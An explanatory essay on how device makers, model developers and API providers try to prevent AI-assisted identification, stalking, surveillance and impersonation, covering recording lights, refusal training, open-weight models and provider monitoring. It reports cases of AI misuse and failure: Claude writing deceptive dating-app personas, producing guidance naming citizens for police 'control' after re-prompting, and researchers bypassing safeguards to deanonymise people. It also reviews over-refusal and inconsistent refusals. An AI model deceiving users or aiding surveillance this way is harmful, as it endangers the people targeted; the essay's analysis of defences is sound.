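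European regulators want more than this. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in its October 2026 *Statement on Smart glasses* that smart glasses allow "near invisible" recording because they are hard to tell from ordinary eyewear. The board asks for bright lights, audio signals or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign when*. It also expects manufacturers to warn bystanders rather than leave this to wearers, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*.

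A brighter light would help people notice that they are being filmed, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed to it. The EDPB says that people who recognise the glasses may still object to being filmed, or may start to behave less naturally around them. The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* reports that France's regulator, the CNIL, called notification devices insufficient in June and said that wearers should obtain consent where appropriate. Someone on a crowded train can see the light but have no room to move away, and the camera has already recorded their face by the time they ask the wearer to stop.

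A bystander who sees the light also can't tell what will happen to the picture. The light blinks in the same way whether the picture ends up in a family album, in a pipeline like I-XRAY or in a face recognition feature such as Meta's unreleased NameTag. Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that Meta sent recordings to contractors who could view and label them for AI development, a use that bystanders could hardly have guessed. On 31 August they expanded the case to cover people who had never bought or worn the glasses but appeared in other people's recordings, according to Fortune (2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Meta says contractors review only some of the material that users share with its AI, after filtering to protect privacy. The people filmed had not agreed to this review, though the wearers may have, and a perfectly reliable light would not have changed that.

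Meta's future glasses may not use the light for everything they capture. In July, two days after Meta announced its anti-tampering update, the Financial Times reported on a prototype with a feature called "super sensing". According to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), the glasses would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask an AI about the day. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the feature runs, though the plans could change. Under those plans, Meta would not store the raw recordings and users could not access them. Meta declined to comment on the prototype.

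Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that Meta's wording allows this. Meta promises that the light will blink when the glasses capture something "for your gallery", which does not cover a photo that an AI analyses but nobody saves. The glasses on sale go beyond this promise. UploadVR lists livestreams, video calls and Live AI, a mode in which the assistant sees what the wearer sees, among the uses that turn the light on. But Meta decides what counts as recording, and it could use its update system to narrow the safeguard as well as to repair it.

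The biggest weakness is still that people can use a different camera. Almost any camera would have worked for I-XRAY, as Meta pointed out. Meta also says that phones and action cameras have no recording light. Critics respond, according to Biometric Update, that glasses are far less conspicuous than a raised phone. That is a good reason to have the light on glasses in particular, but it does little against someone willing to buy a different hidden camera.

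Some institutions no longer rely on the device. In July the New York courts barred glasses with cameras from over 1,240 buildings, Kuo reports, and the courts in Philadelphia later did the same. A guard at the door can apply the rule to every brand, whether or not the glasses' light works. But the bans also cause more false refusals. Road to VR notes that they include smart glasses with prescription lenses, and some blind people use the glasses to have printed text read aloud.

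Better hardware could at least make the warning harder to remove. Kuo describes an Apple patent application, published in August 2026, in which a secure processor plays a sound when recording begins and a separate secure microphone confirms that it played. Ordinary software could not interfere with the check, but the owner would still have the device and unlimited time to work on it.

### Why copiers still refuse banknotes

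The recording light doesn't depend on what the user is trying to do. Two older safeguards were meant to recognise a particular use and refuse it, which is harder.

Colour copiers began refusing to copy banknotes in the 1990s. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified one of the features they detect, a pattern of small circles that many central banks print on their notes. A group of central banks also developed software that recognises protected notes in digital images, and in 2004 Adobe confirmed that it had added the software to Photoshop. The banks did not show Adobe how it worked. More than twenty years later, copiers and image editors still refuse. But some programs have never included the check, and people still print counterfeits on inkjet printers, so the check has not ended amateur forgery. It also hinders artists and teachers, who in many countries may lawfully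 reproduce a note within limits such as size.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did not last as long. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running many calculations, and in early 2021 they were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards, and run it at about half speed. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of products. It said that a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would stop anyone from removing the limit. A month later the company accidentally released a driver that lifted it in some configurations.

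Nvidia extended the limiter to more cards that May. Within months, independent programmers had restored limited cards to about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models. Ethereum abandoned mining four months later.

Counterfeiting and cryptocurrency mining can both be profitable, so the profit motive alone can't explain the difference between the two safeguards. Part of the reason is that central banks design the notes and can add a mark for machines to detect. Detecting the mark is nearly enough to justify a refusal, because few people have a good reason to make a full-size colour copy of a banknote. Nvidia had no such control over mining. It had to infer what a card was being used for from how a program ran on it, and miners wrote that program themselves.

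The two refusals also blocked very different amounts of profit. A miner who got past the limiter earned more the same day, and in most countries broke no law. Only one programmer had to find a solution, because everyone else could download it. A counterfeiter who gets past the copier still needs convincing paper and a cashier who doesn't look closely, and faces prison if caught. Serious counterfeiters can use printing presses instead. The banknote check has probably lasted partly because the people best able to break it have had little reason to.

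The makers' interests differed as well. A copier company loses almost no sales when its machines refuse to copy banknotes, and the central banks approached many companies, so customers could not easily avoid the check by switching brands. Nvidia was limiting mining, a use customers would pay a lot for, while its main rival, AMD, said it would not restrict mining on its own cards.

The limiter was of some use, because it slowed mining for over a year and Ethereum mining ended soon after the complete bypass appeared. But graphics cards stayed well above their list prices throughout 2021, and it's hard to say how many more gamers got one because of the limiter.

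A camera that refused to film strangers without their consent would combine the problems of both cases. Strangers' faces carry no printed mark for it to detect, and most pictures with strangers in them are innocent. Anyone trying to defeat the refusal would own the camera and could see immediately whether an attempt had worked.

Proposed controls on AI chips avoid some of this difficulty by verifying facts about the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported advanced chips, which would help to expose smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A suitably designed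 chip could also prove which firmware it was running, and perhaps how much computing it had done or how many other chips it was working with. It is much harder to establish what the computing is for, because the chip multiplies large tables of numbers, and similar multiplications can help to design a medicine or match a stranger's face. Nvidia at least knew which calculation it wanted to slow down, whereas in face recognition the calculation is the same whether or not the person in the picture agreed to it.

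## Can the foundation model tell when to refuse?

A language model can sometimes infer a request's purpose from its wording, whereas a chip that matches faces only multiplies numbers. If a man asks where his ex-wife has moved and mentions that she has a restraining order against him, a model can recognise the danger, and developers train models to refuse such requests. I-XRAY's requests contained no such warning sign, and a recruiter might have sent the same ones.

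### The case against relying on the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most misuse of language models involves requests that reveal little about their purpose. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page.

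Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the harm in a request usually depends on its context, meaning who is asking and what happens to the answer, and that the model does not receive this context. Someone who wants a phishing email, for example, doesn't need to show the model the attachment. If both claims are true, a model can prevent phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would stop a great deal of honest work. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have been improving for a couple of decades.

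They set aside the tricks that make a model break its own rules, which they consider potentially fixable, and focus on requests that break no rule. For instance, somebody spreading disinformation could ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, so even a model that never wrote anything false could be useful to a propagandist.

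Safety engineers in other fields already accept that safety depends on context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models more often consider what a model might do in any setting, such as whether it would explain how to make a bomb.

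Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual abuse images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without any context. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented. It can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. They moved the example to a footnote, where they say that refusing all intimate images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write any emails.

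That footnote allows for more refusals than the essay's title does. A model that can't tell good requests from bad ones can still do some good by refusing both, if the category of requests is narrow and people lose little without it.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree with much of this, since they say that training models to refuse is not useless. A law teacher who commented on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil also thought the essay's title overstated the case. People can misuse planes and medicines too, and governments still regulate their safety.

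Another commenter disputed the conclusion, arguing that a filter placed in front of a model would need to be about as complex as the model itself, because it has to work out what each request means. This is a good objection to a filter that reads only the same text as the model, but it doesn't apply to an email scanner, which can check where a link leads. A defence outside the model is therefore better only if it has information that the model lacks. In I-XRAY, the next component was a people-search site, which had less information than the model because it received the name the model produced without the web pages it came from.

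### When an agent has the whole task

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mostly about models that answer one request at a time. A model used through an API may have very little information about the context of a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that such a model has no way to determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that person does with its output. It also says that model behaviour alone cannot address every risk.

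Agents can have much more information. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. If someone gave an agent like this I-XRAY's whole job, it would run the face search, read the pages and look up the address, so the model would have the overview that every supplier lacked in 2024. OpenAI also runs a separate check before one of these agents acts, and that check could stop the last step even if the first few had looked innocent.

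The premise that a model lacks context is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but most of the extra context is about the user. A man's messages might show an agent that he is furious with a former girlfriend, which would be a good reason not to find her new address. They would not show whether a stranger on a train minds being identified, and if the user says the stranger agreed, the model cannot check.

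The user also decides how much of the task to hand over. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own. Better context should therefore help most against people who act on impulse and tell the agent exactly what they want, and less against those who expect a refusal and plan around it.

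### Identifying people from what they write

Even a model given the whole task may not refuse it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could work out who was behind a pseudonymous account. They used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers asked an agent to identify each person. It identified 226 of them correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

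They ran smaller tests on two groups of Reddit users and on scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic had published 125 of these interviews, partly redacted, and the researchers chose 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
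| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The scientists' names are the least certain, because the researchers had no list of right answers and judged each match by hand. The other 22 interviews produced "refusals or abstentions", which the paper does not separate. An agent abstains when it has looked for the person but isn't confident enough to give a name, and refuses when it declines to do the job. The refusal rate in this test could therefore have been anything from zero to two-thirds.

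In an earlier study of the same interviews, Li bypassed the model's safeguards and identified 6 of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues didn't try to bypass the safeguards and identified 9 of 33, about the same proportion. The safeguards seem to have made little difference, though the two studies used different sets of scientists.

Real pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they may never have tried to hide, and people who do try presumably give away less. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other accounts better than the rate of correct ones. A skilled investigator could do everything the agent did, but it could take them hours, while the agent took minutes and cost one to four dollars per profile. I-XRAY made a similar saving. In both cases, the people exposed had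 been relying, often without knowing it, on nobody having the time to identify them.

The researchers think training models to refuse might help somewhat, but they are pessimistic about preventing this use. Their reason is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The work can consist of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary use. A model that refused to summarise a person's forum posts would also refuse to help a moderator review a complaint. In a separate experiment on Reddit users, a model declined to summarise the comments of 83 people because the comments contained inappropriate material, not because of privacy.

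This reason applies less well to the Hacker News test. The researchers openly asked the agent to identify each person, and it offered a name for 251 of the 338, so it refused at most about a quarter of the requests. A developer could train a model to refuse more of them. That would stop some people who ask directly, including some with good reasons, such as a woman trying to find out who is sending her threats.

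### Refusing to name faces

Naming a stranger from a photo is a narrower category than summarising text, so a blanket refusal blocks fewer legitimate uses. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images, it trained the model not to say who was in a photo or whether two photos showed the same person, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). In internal tests the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy at identifying them to zero. The rule covered both celebrities and private individuals, so the model didn't have to decide who counted as famous or why the user wanted to know.

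Similarly, the instructions Anthropic published in 2024 for its Claude apps told the model to behave as if it were face blind.

A 98% refusal rate would not have stopped I-XRAY, because the students used PimEyes rather than the language model to identify faces. GPT-4 was also a poor substitute for PimEyes. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that GPT-4 could recognise people who appeared in many online images, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. The refusal therefore applied mainly to people whose faces were already well known. It was more useful as a precaution, in case later models could recognise everyone else.

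Blind people lost the most from this restriction. OpenAI had been working with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, on an assistant that describes what a phone's camera is pointing at. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including friends, strangers they met and themselves. OpenAI conceded that sighted people get this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. The Decoder reported that the service had nevertheless stopped describing people and begun blurring their faces.

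OpenAI then worked on a compromise in which the service could describe faces but not name anyone. A blind man would learn that a woman with grey hair was smiling at him, but not that she was his sister. The company hoped to let blind people identify others someday, and asked publicly whether they should receive special consideration.

Be My Eyes is better placed than the model to make such an exception, because it knows whom its service is for. But even if the user is blind, the person in the picture may not have agreed to be identified, and a sighted user might pretend to be blind. A narrower feature could recognise only friends who had agreed to let the user store their photos. That would meet much of the need without searching the web for anyone's face. Yet a developer could not have built it on GPT-4V's image comparison, because the model refused to compare any two photos of a person.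 Saltzer and colleagues expected this kind of drawback from putting a function in a shared lower layer.

### Refusing to imitate voices

OpenAI found a rule for voices that is easier to check. A speaking model like GPT-4o could imitate a person from a short recording. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company allowed only a few preset voices, which it had created with actors. It trained the model to use them and added a classifier, a separate program that compares the speech with the chosen voice as the model produces it and cuts off the output if the two don't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

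The classifier only has to compare the output with the approved voice, just as a copier only has to detect the mark on a banknote. It doesn't need information about who is speaking, whether they consented or what the user intends. It also guards against accidents, since testers had found rare cases in which the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked.

The drawback is that the model cannot imitate anyone, even a patient who is losing her voice to illness and would like to keep it. The classifier's precision was also imperfect, at 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one in 25 of the English outputs it flagged in testing was acceptable. That share could be much higher in ordinary use, where real deviations are rare, for the same reason that most refusals in the earlier search example were false. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might disconnect too many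 conversations in languages other than English.

This classifier isn't part of the foundation model. OpenAI runs it alongside the model on its own computers, so anyone who obtained only the model's files would not have it. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o itself to refuse to identify a speaker by voice alone, but to answer if the words were a famous quotation. For example, if someone recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer Abraham Lincoln. Training raised the model's accuracy from 83% to 98% on requests it should refuse, and from 70% to 83% on requests it should answer.

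Both safeguards cover only GPT-4o. A fraudster who wants to imitate a particular person's voice would more likely use a voice-cloning service, where the obstacle, if any, is a consent check.

### From fixed rules to judgment

OpenAI has since moved towards giving its models more discretion. Its 2025 Model Spec kept some absolute limits, including a ban on using the models for mass surveillance, but reserved its highest-level rules for cases where they were necessary across a broad range of users. The company compared AI to basic internet infrastructure, and its reasoning resembles the end-to-end argument. It also promised to safeguard people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, that protects the person using the model, but not Hoda, who had no interaction with the model that helped to identify him.

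The October 2026 version gives people like Hoda a better claim. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises its guidance around five values and says that models should use good judgment where their instructions don't settle the matter. One of the values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend.

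Judgment could reduce false refusals, since a model might answer a historian who asks about a photo of Alan Turing but refuse someone who photographs a woman on a bus and asks who she is. Judgment is also harder to test than a blanket rule. OpenAI could use GPT-4V's 98% refusal rate as a measure of success because the right answer was always to refuse. If the right answer depends on the situation, testers first have to agree on what it is.

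A model with good judgment should at least respond to the same request in the same way. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked models to alter pictures of people and repeated each request five times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT refused fairly often, but it sometimes complied with a request it had refused on another try. The refusal rate also differed depending on whether the request described the person as gay or straight. Inconsistent refusals are a weak safeguard, because a person who wants a picture can keep asking until the model complies.

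The people in a picture can also affect whether a model refuses. *VISTA* (2026) compares how often six older models refused questions about people from five demographic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time when the person was Asian and 49% when they were Middle Eastern. Qwen2-VL's rate ranged from 35% for Black people to 51% for Asian people. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, hardly ever refused. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, since Qwen2-VL typically replied that people should not be judged on their appearance. But that reason applies equally to every group, so it can't explain why the rates differed.

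Attaching a blank image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of open-weight models on 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones, first as text alone and then with a blank image attached. The requests covered many subjects and were not specifically about faces.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: text only | With blank image | Harmful requests refused: text only | With blank image |
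|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

A blank image made all three models more cautious about everything, even though it reveals nothing about the user's purpose. Like a stricter filter, they caught more harmful requests but also turned away many more people who had asked for something harmless. These small models are therefore responding partly to things that have nothing to do with harm, though the strongest models may well be steadier.

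### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models differ a great deal in what they refuse. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested how models that interpret images handle tasks involving personal information. Phi-3.5-vision often refused English questions about identity, health and finances, while the Qwen3-VL models seldom refused in most categories and so extracted sensitive information more consistently. A user refused by one of these models can download another for free instead of trying to persuade the first or giving up. Anyone who has a model's files can also alter its behaviour.

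This limits what refusals by hosted models can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every hosted model refused 98% of harmful requests, and that four out of five refused users turned to an open-weight model that complied. The refusals would then stop about 20% of the harm that hosted models would otherwise have done. Coverage would also fall if open-weight models became easy enough for anyone to run, because more people would start with them and never encounter a hosted model's refusal. The provider of a hosted model can also review an account's past requests, which it can't do when someone runs a downloaded model.

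Refusals by hosted models still matter for people who would never install a model themselves. Ardayfio and Nguyen could easily have replaced ChatGPT, but an angry ex-husband may use whatever assistant is already on his phone. How much refusals matter also depends on how good a model the task requires.

I-XRAY didn't need a very good language model. PimEyes had already done the difficult part, and a small downloaded model can find a name and an occupation in a few paragraphs of text. A telephone scam doesn't need a very good model either, because the cloned voice is what persuades the victim, and the script may be only a few sentences about a lost wallet. An ordinary program can pass results from one service to the next without a language model.

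Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model's release by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do. They considered the added risk substantial when open models are used to make intimate images without consent. The added risk from a model's ability to read web pages must be close to zero, since so many available models can already read them.

Working out who wrote a set of pseudonymous posts is harder, and a stronger model may keep an advantage there. Lermen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at two settings, one of which let it reason for longer. At 90% precision, the model found about 55% of the matches with either setting. At 99% precision, longer reasoning raised the share from 36% to 45%. On Reddit discussions of films, where people reveal much less about themselves, longer reasoning helped even at 90% precision, raising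 the share from 5.2% to 8.5%.

The results suggest that extra ability matters most when there are few clues or mistakes have serious consequences, though more reasoning time isn't the same as a better model. Somebody unmasking thousands of critics can't check every name by hand, so he has reason to want the best model available, and its provider has some chance to refuse him. A stalker looking for one woman can check a doubtful match himself, perhaps by looking at her photos, so he can make do with a weaker model run at home.

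## What can an API provider see that its model cannot?

In April 2026 a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which only about one profile in four belonged to a real person. Claude wrote the messages for the rest, over 4,700 personas who talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app. No single exchange showed that the studio was charging for the messages while advertising everyone as human. The harm occasionally came up in the model's reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but the model kept writing as the persona.

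Unlike the model, Anthropic could see about 2.36 million messages coming from many throwaway accounts. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so Anthropic could learn about the business as well as the conversations.

The operator of a hosted model typically has a customer's email address, payment details and IP address. It can also see when requests arrive, how many there are and what the same account asked last week. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts, the model's answers and the results of automatic checks for up to 30 days.

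Any of these records can expose a customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes people who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consulting firm but wrote in the simplified characters normal in mainland China and kept mainland office hours. In a romance scam run from Cambodia, some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A model translating one of the scam's flirtatious messages would not have had access to that information.

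### From usage rules to suspension

Monitoring starts with usage rules. Anthropic, for example, forbids non-consensual surveillance and profiling. A provider with such a rule could have closed the I-XRAY students' account even if they had broken no law.

Classifiers screen what goes into the model and what comes out, and they can block an exchange or flag it. Google combines them with protections inside its Gemini models. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time has no more context than the model, so investigators also review accounts over longer periods. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or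 creating a website, so it looks for patterns of behaviour.

A provider can also ask who the customer is. In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API and gave those that passed access to advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The check requires a physical government document and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. That limit may matter more than knowing the customer's name, because a banned customer can get a new email address much faster than a new passport. Anthropic can demand identification when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

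Identity checks allow graduated access, where everyone gets the ordinary service but only vetted customers get the riskiest abilities. Anthropic has concluded that this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities, because classifiers cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent. Graduated access would do little to prevent I-XRAY, because its language-model step was so simple that any provider would offer it to everyone.

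The last step is suspension. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But some banned customers return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Anthropic's models, and the operator was back within days.

### Surveillance and impersonation accounts

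OpenAI caught some surveillance projects when users asked ChatGPT to help write documents for them. In 2025 it banned a user who wanted plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The first user may have been using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to hide a connection from China. Apart from that, the users' own descriptions of the work seem to have given them away. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had used either system.

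OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request, for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data and none on collecting it. The users wrote in simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and used the vocabulary of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify their employer.

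Anthropic stopped a more advanced project in June 2026. A customer that Anthropic links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor, was giving Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned the writers' locations, demographic groups and political leanings. The system's abilities closely matched those described in a company brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages against real targets.

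Two Iranian units had got much further by the time Anthropic banned their 16 accounts. One had built and released a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. The other had analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both were connecting their tools to the same case-management system, which helped reveal who they worked for. Claude had refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards had let through many requests to build software for profiling them.

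In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the account. It closed the account too late to stop the surveillance, because the platform runs on local computers with local models and the ban only ended Claude's help with the engineering. Anthropic had far more power to stop the project linked to S2T, which was still sending its posts to Claude in batches.

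Most of the impersonators were already operating. In one case, scammers posing as lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center offered to recover fraud victims' money for a fee. They used ChatGPT to translate their messages and make a fake bar association card. OpenAI found no evidence that the law firms were licensed, and some of their addresses didn't seem to exist. The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. The supposed Hong Kong consultants were at an earlier stage. They had drafted emails to US officials and asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had sent the emails.

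Anthropic also found people linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, impersonating a real activist. They had Claude analyze about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know about the impersonation. The people shared no account infrastructure, but they used the same methods and often mentioned the group's leadership.

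Google's cases come mainly from hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to gather information about potential targets, and Google (2026) says it disabled the associated accounts. Google also gets clues from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's work and activity in Gemini, so Google may be able to start from a victim and work back to an account.

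All these reports describe only what the companies caught. Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel, not typical. Its study of hackers covered 832 banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to assess them. A careful user who never explained his purpose is likely to be missing from both the cases and the study. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from such reports without knowing how many harmful accounts went unnoticed, and that number is unknown.

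Some of the failures that came to light were serious. Claude refused to prepare a report for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could include coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic admits that in a related case the model complied over many sessions without any intervention.

### Three providers, three ordinary tasks

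Suppose a man photographs a woman on a train, runs the picture through a face search engine and wants to meet her under false pretences. He sends each remaining step to a different company's model.

| Provider | Task it receives | Ordinary reason for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| A | Find the name and employer in six web pages | Checking a job applicant |
| B | Summarise a choir's public calendar | Looking for a choir to join |
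| C | Write a friendly message to a former colleague | Getting back in touch |

None of the providers has a reason to object, and reviewing his accounts wouldn't help if each contained only a few requests like these. As in I-XRAY, only the user's own program combines the steps.

No provider suspects him, so sharing suspicions wouldn't expose him. The providers would have to match his accounts and combine his requests. Doing that for every customer would mean collecting in one place what millions of people had asked three different companies, and whoever held that database could profile people far more thoroughly than I-XRAY did.

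Sharing helps more when each provider has a weak suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use all three services, ten of them for harmful purposes. Each provider flags half of the harmful users and 1% of the others. A provider working alone would flag five harmful users and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the three shared their flags and investigated only people whom at least two had flagged, the chance of investigation would be 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5 for a harmful user and about 0.0003 for an innocent one. They would still find five harmful users but investigate only about 30 innocent people.

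This result depends on the providers making unrelated mistakes, but a journalist who investigates people might look suspicious to all three. It also depends on the providers being able to tell which accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult if that person registers each one under different details.

Some AI companies already share information under a formal agreement, but they designed it for other dangers. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. They share information about flaws in models, attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as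 help with biological weapons. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the information stays useful and members keep taking part.

The list doesn't mention surveillance or impersonation of individuals, and a man who pays for three subscriptions to find one woman hardly fits any of its categories. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. That would still leave out face search engines and people-search sites.

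Companies also pass on tips about particular cases. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of 50. After a tip from Meta, OpenAI investigated a likely Russian account whose articles appeared under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. In the dating-app case, Anthropic alerted the companies whose models had edited the profile pictures and suggested replies. In each case, one company had already recognised that something was wrong.

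### What monitoring costs other customers

A provider needs records to review an account over time, but some businesses cannot easily let another company keep them. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone. The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking.

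Anthropic at first required data from its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, makes certain models unavailable to customers who don't agree to share data with the model's provider. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave way after business customers objected. Anthropic is now introducing a system that lets organisations keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control, and is temporarily offering some of them zero retention.

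OpenAI is testing a different compromise, a system that would look for patterns of misuse across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If it works, OpenAI could monitor an account without reading the conversations, but it would have less evidence for deciding whether an alarm was false.

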